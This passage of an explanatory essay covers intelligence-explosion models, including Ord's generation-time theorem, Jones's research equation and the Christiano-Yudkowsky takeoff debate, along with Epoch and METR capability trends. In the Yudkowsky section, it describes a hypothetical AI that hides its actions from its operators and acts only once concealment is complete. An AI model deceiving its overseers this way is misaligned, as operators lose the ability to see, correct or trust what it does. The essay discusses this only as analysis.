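Davidson and colleagues expect these explosions to come in sequence, partly because they involve different delays. Training a new AI system takes about three months, doubling the number of chips takes roughly a year, and building a chip factory takes several years. If AI took over software and chip research on the same day, it could complete about four rounds of software improvement before the better chips arrived in large numbers.

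They also expect AI to take over software work first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can watch their own programmers and produce their own training data. Chip research relies on specialists at other companies, who often pass on their skills by apprenticeship, and on physical experiments that are slow to give feedback. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

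The earlier loops would keep running after the later ones began, since each new chip allows new software designed for it. But there could be a lull in between. In Davidson and colleagues' "bumpy" scenario, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and improvements in chips and factories drive progress later, slowly at first. In their "rapid" scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other two loops so much that there is no noticeable lull. In their "gradual" scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and doesn't accelerate until robots are building the factories.

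These scenarios would look quite different to a forecaster. The bumpy one might contain a clear discontinuity, followed by years in which people who had predicted an explosion seemed wrong. The gradual one could end at a much higher level without ever jumping.

### From computing to ability

Ten times as much effective compute does not make an AI system ten times as capable. Measured ability has tended to rise with the logarithm of compute, which means that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Davidson and colleagues use the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as their unit. Each step of this size has taken about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, so

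number of steps = log10(increase in effective compute) / 3

The software explosion would then amount to about four such steps, the full-stack explosion on Earth about eight, and the version that uses the whole sun about eleven. Eight steps sounds far less dramatic than a trillion trillion times, but both describe the same 24 orders of magnitude. The rule is based on only a few generations of models, and nobody has tested it across anything like eight steps. Davidson and Houlden point out that it could overestimate progress if good training data becomes expensive to produce, or underestimate it if researchers find designs that make better use of extra computing.

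They also use estimates by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate what two steps might mean. Suppose a company begins with 30,000 AI systems that match the best human experts in AI research and think 30 times as fast. After a millionfold increase in effective compute, it might have 30 million of them thinking 120 times as fast. Each would also be better at the work, with a lead over the best human expert about three times as large as that expert's lead over a typical expert at a leading AI company.

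These figures are guesses, but they show why a logarithm need not mean small gains. Whether a curve looks logarithmic also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose scores on Elo, the standard rating system, have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. The same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have therefore grown exponentially.

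Gains of the same size can also differ in value. Suppose a job has a thousand steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets 99% of steps right will finish the job about once in 23,000 attempts. Making mistakes a hundred times less often raises its success rate to 90%, and another hundredfold improvement raises it only to 99.9%. The first improvement makes a useless system useful and the second hardly matters, though both are gains of two orders of magnitude. Ord notes that a measure such as the average time between failures could even go to infinity without anything strange happening, because the system would have stopped making mistakes at that kind of task.

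### Ceilings below the physical limits

Ord lists several reasons self-improving AI might also level off long before it reached the limits of physics. Even a perfect silicon chip may fall far short of the best possible computer, and even a perfect neural network may make poor use of its computing power. Training data may lack information about many subjects, especially skills that people find hard to put into words. The process might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it. If so, two intelligence explosions could end at very different levels, depending on the AI that started each one.

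People who expect a large intelligence explosion can reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find the next kind of chip or algorithm. That is plausible for algorithms, which a company can change quickly. A new kind of chip would probably need new factories, so a software explosion could reach the limits of existing hardware and stay there for years.

Ord's concern about training applies even if effective compute grows without limit. Much recent progress has come from practice on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Where a computer can't check the answers, more practice may not help much. An AI with unlimited effective compute might therefore still be worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

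The last limit is on what intelligence can achieve. Ord points out that even an ideal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player with only a king left will lose to any competent amateur who still has a king and queen.

Prediction has similar limits. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more accurately by about 40. Even if all 24 orders of magnitude could go into better measurements, the forecast would reach only about 160 days further.

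The experimental delays that Amodei expects in biology would slow even an ideal reasoner. It could choose a better drug to test, and perhaps find early signs that the drug works, but finding out whether patients survive for five years would still take about five years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* treats very rapid progress in AI as quite plausible, but asks whether a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding back other technology.

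### What a total of 24 orders of magnitude predicts

A gain of 24 orders of magnitude could be gradual or abrupt. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, and at that rate the gain would take 24 years, with no break in the trend. Davidson and colleagues think it is at least conceivable that effective compute could one day double every day or so. Companies can already make and test some software improvements within a day, and fruit flies, which build small brains as they reproduce, can double their numbers in little more than a day. If effective compute doubled daily, the same gain would take about 80 days.

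The estimates do suggest that lack of room for improvement is unlikely to keep the gains small. Even Davidson and Houlden's low figure of six orders of magnitude for software would allow two more steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 without better chips or more factories. They count those steps from an AI that can already do the work of human researchers. Someone who expects self-improvement to stop early therefore needs a reason other than the laws of physics, such as one of Ord's lower ceilings or the possibility that each improvement makes the next one too hard to find.

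## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

In Solomonoff's model, the simplest model of self-improvement, AI researchers speed up the computers they run on. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into four years. The model assumes that no improvement makes the next one harder to find.

### Solomonoff's machine researchers

That series simplifies the original model, in which progress is slower. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machine researchers becoming more numerous rather than faster. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that this pace would rise in proportion to the total number of human and artificial computer scientists. A fixed yearly budget buys machine scientists, who make computers cheaper, so the next year's budget buys more machine scientists.

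He wrote this as two equations. The size of the research community is c, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the yearly budget:

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 c

In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the budget buys. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. With the constant set to 0.173, a community of size 1 halves the cost of computing power every four years.

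If a year's budget could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21. With the tenth-size budget, the community takes just over five years to double and nearly ten years to grow tenfold, but only one more year to reach a hundredfold.

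Solomonoff predicted a research community at least a hundred times larger within those 11 years. He did not expect anything to become infinite, noting that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down. The model's weakest assumption is that every halving of the cost takes the same amount of research. Solomonoff admitted that beyond the technologies already in sight, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". The model also leaves out the time it takes to build new chip factories.

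### Chalmers's premises and Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers argues separately for each of his three steps from human-level AI to superintelligence. For the first, he argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it too. For the second, he argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can improve, as they have improved almost every program ever written. Copying a human brain, for example, is not such a method, because a more exact copy would be no more intelligent than the original.

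The third step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its maker, 49 generations produce a hundredfold gain. If the first gain is 10% but each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never passes about 21%.

Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the technology itself. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggests that the fairly small gap in ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

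In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy improvements, so it is no guide to the fortieth generation of machines. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

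Chalmers has an answer to the second objection, because he also restates his argument without mentioning intelligence. This version needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as doing science. He has no good answer to the first objection, because one example can't show that returns will hold up over dozens of generations.

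The proportionality thesis also leaves out time. Forty-nine generations might take an afternoon or a thousand years, and Chalmers expects them to be quick mainly because the machines will run on fast hardware. Bostrom's 2014 book puts time into the model with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise sharply after the crossover, his term for the point at which the system's own work drives most of its improvement.

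*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, shows how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. This saves them 0.05% of their time, so they make the next improvement only 0.05% faster. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, a 10% improvement in those products would speed up the next one by nearly 10%.

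After the crossover, the outcome depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant while optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential. Bostrom works out a more explosive case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for each further unit of improvement. In this case, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

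Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from Moore's law. He reasoned that if roughly constant effort had kept doubling the power of computers, each unit of improvement must have become easier to make. But Thorstad cites an estimate that the research needed to keep Moore's law going rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

*Superintelligence 6* adds that Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance include gains that developers would probably use much earlier. He suggested, for example, that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading the whole internet. A commenter replied that the AI would probably have read most of it on the way to human level. Companies have trained language models in roughly this way.

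### The growth equation

Both of Bostrom's cases fit one equation, in which A is the level of technology, k is a constant and p is the growth exponent:

dA/dt = k A^p

The value of p is 1 when recalcitrance is constant and 2 when recalcitrance falls. It is also 2 in the series of doublings that take two years, one year and half a year, and in Kremer's rule for population.

To find the threshold for acceleration, suppose A has just doubled. The rate of improvement is now 2^p times its previous value, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, since going from 2 to 4 is twice as far as going from 1 to 2. The next doubling therefore takes 2 / 2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the last one.

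If p is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and if p is 0.8, each takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes a year.

| Growth exponent | Time for each doubling | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times the last | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | the same as the last | 10 years | 20 years |
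| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. At 0.8, improvement fades only in that its percentage growth rate keeps falling. It never stops, and a thousandfold gain in twenty years would still be extraordinary.

The equation assumes the same exponent at every level of technology and has no upper limit. It also doesn't explain where the exponent comes from.

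### When ideas get harder to find

The usual explanation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published an equation for research in 1995. Ord gives it as:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers who duplicate or obstruct one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%. (Solomonoff, by contrast, thought a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew.) β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.5, each time technology doubles, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate only 71% as high as before.

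With a fixed number of researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is less than one, so progress fades. Jones, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, attributed technology's steady growth to the growing number of researchers.

AI could replace population growth in this equation. Suppose AI does all the research, C is the computing power available to run it, and A is now the efficiency of its software. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

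dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is now 1 + λ − β. If computing power stays fixed, progress accelerates when the exponent is above one, that is, when λ is greater than β.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, state the same condition in terms of the returns to research, λ/β. This ratio is the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

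A case without any duplicated work shows why the threshold is one. If the returns are 2, doubling the total research effort doubles the software's efficiency twice, which gives four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work as the last, but with four times the workers it takes half as long. If the returns are 1, the workforce doubles along with the work required, so the next doubling takes the same time. If they are 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long.

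Both quantities are often called r, which is confusing. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, while Eth and Davidson use it for the returns to research. The two reach 1 together but otherwise differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns are 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1, so each doubling of A takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, the returns are still 1.2, but the exponent is 1.05 and each doubling takes 0.97 times as long. The returns therefore determine whether progress accelerates, but working out how sharply also requires the exponent.

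One of Thorstad's main objections to the singularity hypothesis is that ideas get harder to find. Drug companies developed more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would not escape this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, whoever is working on it. Even a small decline in research productivity would become large over many cycles of self-improvement.

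This is true, but Jones's equation already includes it. The number of AI researchers would also compound over many cycles, so the outcome depends on which effect compounds faster. Drug research doesn't have this feedback loop, because a better drug doesn't create more chemists.

Thorstad's figure for Moore's law shows how much difficulty a loop could overcome. Research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That implies returns to research of about 5. If AI had been doing the research and running on the chips it designed, those returns would have been far above the threshold, even though progress had become 18 times harder. But this history doesn't show that returns would stay so high near the physical limits of chips, and the calculation leaves out the growing cost of factories.

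A better version of Thorstad's objection is that β might not stay constant. In Jones's equation, each doubling of technology makes further progress harder by the same factor, however advanced the technology already is. If ideas instead became drastically scarcer at some level of technology, the returns would drop below one and the acceleration would end.

### Bottlenecks

The last equation also assumes that AI does all the research and that the research needs no other input. Thorstad objects that any one slow step could hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. If AI did nine-tenths of the work a hundred times faster, research would speed up about 9.2-fold. If AI did that share a thousand times faster, the speed-up would be about 9.9-fold.

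Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. It would end the acceleration because better AI would hardly speed up research any more, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find. But before progress slowed, research would be going almost ten times as fast as it had without AI. The limit would also go away if someone found a way to automate or avoid the slow step.

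Researchers have since built partial bottlenecks into the models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats AI research as a network of feedback loops. It measures each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength, and progress accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one.

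Suppose making algorithms 1% more efficient has two effects. It directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.5%. It also makes AI 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.7%. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 1.06%, and progress accelerates because this is more than 1%. If a shortage of computers for experiments reduces the 0.7% to 0.5%, the total falls to 0.9% and progress fades.

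A shortage of human judgement, training data or computing power could weaken a link in this way. But a larger economy could pay for more chips and data, which would strengthen the links again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. They use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. They roughly estimate that the loops in AI research are still too weak to sustain an acceleration but are getting stronger.

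### What exactly is growing?

Thorstad also doubts that the quantity in these models is intelligence. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers became about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

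In the model behind the returns condition, however, A is the efficiency of AI software rather than its intelligence. If a company can run 33 million copies of an AI researcher where it used to run one, it has 33 million times as much labour, even if no copy is more intelligent. The parameter λ accounts for copies getting in one another's way.

That answers the objection but makes the conclusion more modest. Ord points out that this kind of model describes a "labour explosion", and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He thinks such a model could still serve as a lower limit, because AI researchers could also choose to work on making their successors more intelligent. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become much better at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

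Thorstad is right that the choice of scale matters, and Chalmers concedes that his own argument would fail on some scales. As with chess ratings, the same progress can look explosive on one scale and steady on another. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale. Ord notes that if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. The exceptions are measures with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions an AI answers correctly.

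### The time each round takes

In all the equations so far, feedback is instantaneous, so even the smallest gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But a real AI company has to finish training a new system before that system can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

If the growth exponent is 2, A and k both start at 1, and time is measured in years, the growth equation makes A infinite after one year. If the gains instead arrive only at the end of each year, each round adds A² to A. A is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. This growth is far faster than exponential, but A is still finite.

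With a fixed generation time, A can't become infinite by any date, however much each round adds, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum above zero.

Ord's theorem states exactly when growth is singular. Two conditions must both hold:

1. The generation times of all the rounds, added together for ever, come to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time.
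2. The gains from all the rounds, added together for ever, have no upper limit. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

Both conditions must hold for growth to be singular. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. These times add up without limit, so growth can't be singular. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 101 years. Growth is then singular even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

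Ord uses nearly this pair of examples to show how much depends on the generation time, but they also show that a singularity may matter little in practice, since people living through the first loop, which has none, would see far more change. In that loop, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years, yet its growth is not singular. In the second example, A becomes infinite in about 101 years, but after ten years it has risen by less than 11.

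A large category of growth is therefore super-exponential but not singular. The growth equation cannot produce it, because any exponent above one gives singular growth. Some related equations can, such as one in which the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, a form Kurzweil preferred because it avoids infinity. Once a loop has a minimum generation time, all growth faster than exponential falls into this category, so Ord treats it as the normal case.

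A rising growth rate therefore does not by itself show that a mathematical singularity is coming. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. It would grow about 310-fold in a year, but even if the pattern continued forever, the measure would still be finite at every date.

### Phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to zero. Some self-improvement loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it and gives it tools. But those loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon. Improving the main stage of a model's training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

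Suppose each round of self-improvement doubles AI's ability, the first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum length for a round, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years, and ability would become infinite. If no round can take less than a month, the loop reaches that minimum after 24 rounds, a little over nine years from the start, when ability has grown almost 17-millionfold. At the ten-year mark, ability has grown about 8.6-billionfold, and after that it grows about 4,000-fold a year.

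Ord describes such an explosion in phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth at roughly the familiar pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster than before. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches one of the ceilings Ord lists.

A forecaster who fitted a curve to the second phase might predict a singularity within a few years. The forecast could still be right about most of the rise, even though growth would not become infinite.

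Ord finds this sequence plausible, but it depends on every round improving AI by the same proportion, and diminishing returns make that doubtful. If each round added only a fixed amount once generation time had reached its minimum, growth would become linear instead of exponential.

The phases also bear on Thorstad's most general objection, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He defines the singularity hypothesis as sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ord's theorem is a further reason to doubt hyperbolic growth. But a large, fast change requires much less than the hypothesis claims. In the example, the super-exponential phase ends after nine years, by which time ability has grown by seven orders of magnitude. Ord also notes that if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated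 it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

Researchers will struggle to tell which path AI is on. If ability takes a year to double at first, it grows a thousandfold in 9.4 years with a growth exponent of 1.02 and in 10.7 years with an exponent of 0.98. Only the first is accelerating, but measurements of AI are so rough that researchers might not be able to tell the two apart for most of that time. A few years of high or low returns wouldn't settle whether an explosion will happen either, because returns could change later. For this reason Ord wants researchers to track generation times as well as returns, and he suggests that governments could require the leading AI companies to report theirs.

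## Has AI advanced smoothly or in jumps so far?

On the broadest measures of ability, AI has advanced fairly smoothly since 2023, except that its pace roughly doubled in 2024. Several events in 2026 looked like jumps, but those that can be compared with an earlier trend amounted to months of progress at the old rate, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity. Mathematics is the hardest case to judge, because nobody was tracking a suitable measure before AI began solving famous problems.

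### Christiano's test

Christiano argued for smooth progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and proposed a test based on the world economy. By the definition that AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year, and a doubling over eight years before it first doubles within two. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% annual growth, and doubling it in four years requires 19%. Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and would have called this one moderate.

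Christiano's main reason is that people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and that it is usually almost as useful. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that this is common because most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. The arquebus, an early gun, did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower and much less accurate. Muskets and rifles gradually improved on it. Jumps tend to happen when few people are working on a problem, or when nothing works until every part is in place, as with the atomic bomb.

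Christiano also argued that investment should make AI progress smoother. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it, because the investor would have made enormous profits in those six months. He similarly expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it, so research should speed up gradually.

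### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat that they later published. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come first but denied that they would have nearly as much effect, writing that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways."

One of his examples was AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind. It added little to existing techniques, but it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He also asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now had a tenth of Amazon's market value.

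His most interesting example is an AI that wants to hide its actions from its operators. If it could conceal only 95% of what it was doing, it would expect to get caught and would do nothing suspicious. Once it could conceal everything, it might act. A small gain in ability would then cause a large change in behaviour, as adding the 57th layer did in Fermi's reactor.

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. He thought regulation and slow adoption limited growth more than technology did. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would not get it to people much sooner.

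These examples show that smooth improvement can have abrupt effects, but some are weak evidence about AI. In Amazon's market, a small lead in quality can win most of the customers, so a rival with 95% of its ideas might have had a website nearly as good and still failed. AlphaGo is better evidence, since playing strength doesn't depend on winning customers. But few people had a strong commercial reason to improve Go programs, and Christiano's argument is about technologies that many companies are paying to improve.

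Christiano's economic test has its own weakness, because steady progress in AI could fail it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI might improve gradually but have little effect on world output until just before it transformed the economy. A reply under the essay, evidently by Christiano, gives a borderline case in which AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. If human output is one unit, world output first doubles within a year when AI's output grows from one unit to three, raising the total from two to four. Over the previous four years, AI's output grew from almost nothing to one unit, so the total rose from just over one unit to two. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy just passes the test.

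If AI's output grew tenfold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people. Apart from ordinary growth, the economy would have grown by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so it would fail the test even though AI's output had followed a perfect exponential curve.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, puts Christiano's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. In the reply under the essay, the estimate rises from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but nearly all of that probability is for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagree less about whether the economy will meet the definition of a fast takeoff than about how far past that boundary it might go.

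### The Epoch Capabilities Index

World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so the test has no result yet. Measures of what AI can do provide earlier evidence. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

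Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record when they came out. The record for ordinary language models rose by about 6 points a year until early 2025. The record for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

The new line also started higher. In September 2024 it was nearly five points above the old one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5, AI was nearly three years ahead of the old line, mostly because the new line is steeper.

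Since the break, the largest step from one record to the next has been six points, from o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 in December. At the new rate, a six-point gain would take about five months, but this one took three. The index can't detect jumps much smaller than this because its scores are uncertain. For Claude Fable 5, the 90% interval runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to more than five months of progress.

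Progress also paused briefly after Claude Fable 5. No model released in the next eleven weeks beat its score, and by late August the record was about two months behind the trend. If the trend holds, a record-setting model released in mid-November 2026 should score about 168, and Epoch is 90% confident that it would score between 164 and 174. A score of 180 would be a clear break from the trend, though still less than a year ahead of it.

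The change of pace in 2024 is fairly well established. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted these three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times faster. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data can't show whether progress sped up once or has been accelerating all along.

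The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. A model has only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, which differs from how companies have been training their models. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

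An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, instead dated the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and estimated that progress on the index had become 90% faster. The acceleration seems real, but its date and cause are less certain.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* counts a sudden change in the rate of progress as a discontinuity, as well as a sudden change in level. By that definition, there may have been one in 2024, which is mild evidence against Christiano. But other companies soon caught up. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first two reasoning models appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one that scored higher than both.

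GPT-4 may have been a bigger leap. It scored 126 in March 2023, and PaLM 2-L, a large model that Google released two months later, scored only 115. At the rate of progress that followed, closing that gap would take nearly two years. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since. However, this version of the index begins in 2023, so it has no earlier trend to compare GPT-4 with.

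### METR's time horizon

The other main measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. If a model completes about half of the tasks that take a person an hour, its time horizon is one hour.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. With the larger set, the doubling time over the whole record was 196.5 days, or about six and a half months. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimates that the horizon has doubled faster since 2024, about every three and a half months, but warns that this may reflect which tasks METR chose.

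In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again* after making forecasts that looked too cautious within a month. When the forecasts were made, the best model METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. The best horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026 on the old trend, or more than 60 if it doubled every three and a half months.

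METR's tasks cannot distinguish between these forecasts. As Ord notes, they take people 16 hours at most, and METR does not consider them suitable for estimating longer horizons. A reply to a critical essay about the measure, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, accepts that Claude Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR could measure accurately, that the error bars are wide, and that there are too few long tasks. The measure therefore stopped being reliable in 2026, when it would have been most useful for detecting a jump.

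The method of averaging affects the results. When several people completed the same task, METR used the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than the ordinary average does. According to METR (2026), using the ordinary average would raise the times by about 25%. That equals about two months of progress at the long-run rate. METR also warns in its running list, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may skip some models or test them late. Such gaps can make the next step look larger than it was.

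An AI with a time horizon of ten hours can't necessarily take over all of people's ten-hour tasks. METR points out that some work is only worth automating if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take longer to fix.

The speed of these trends also makes it very hard for AI to produce a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Ten years of progress at METR's long-run rate is between 18 and 19 doublings, or about a 390,000-fold increase. A five-hour horizon would have to jump to about two million hours, nearly a thousand years of full-time work. But even a jump worth one year of progress would multiply the horizon by 3.6, which could matter a great deal to anyone who had planned for the old trend.

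### One record, three shapes

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, chess programs' ratings rise in a straight line while their odds of winning grow exponentially. To extend this example, suppose a program starts 800 rating points below a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year. The table shows its progress on three scales.

| Year | Rating compared with the opponent | Odds of winning, ignoring draws | Share of games won |
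|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 below | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 4 | 400 below | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 8 | equal | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 400 above | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 above | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The rating rises steadily, and the odds of winning grow tenfold every four years. But the share of games won rises by only 8 percentage points in the first four years and by 41 in the next four. Someone who followed only that share might think the program had made a breakthrough around year six.

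In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about whether AI had advanced smoothly or in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, at which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeeded. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

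Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the answers were scored. Suppose a model must get all five digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave credit for partly correct answers, the sudden gains in arithmetic became smooth.

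This was good evidence that the models' underlying ability had improved gradually. The jumps still matter, because an answer with four of its five digits correct is of little use to someone who needs a sum done. Both Christiano and Yudkowsky can therefore find support here, Christiano in the gradual improvement and Yudkowsky in the sudden change in what the model is useful for.

### Finding software flaws

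One candidate for a jump in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model could find security flaws in software on its own. In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, according to *The Epoch Brief*. That was more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release.

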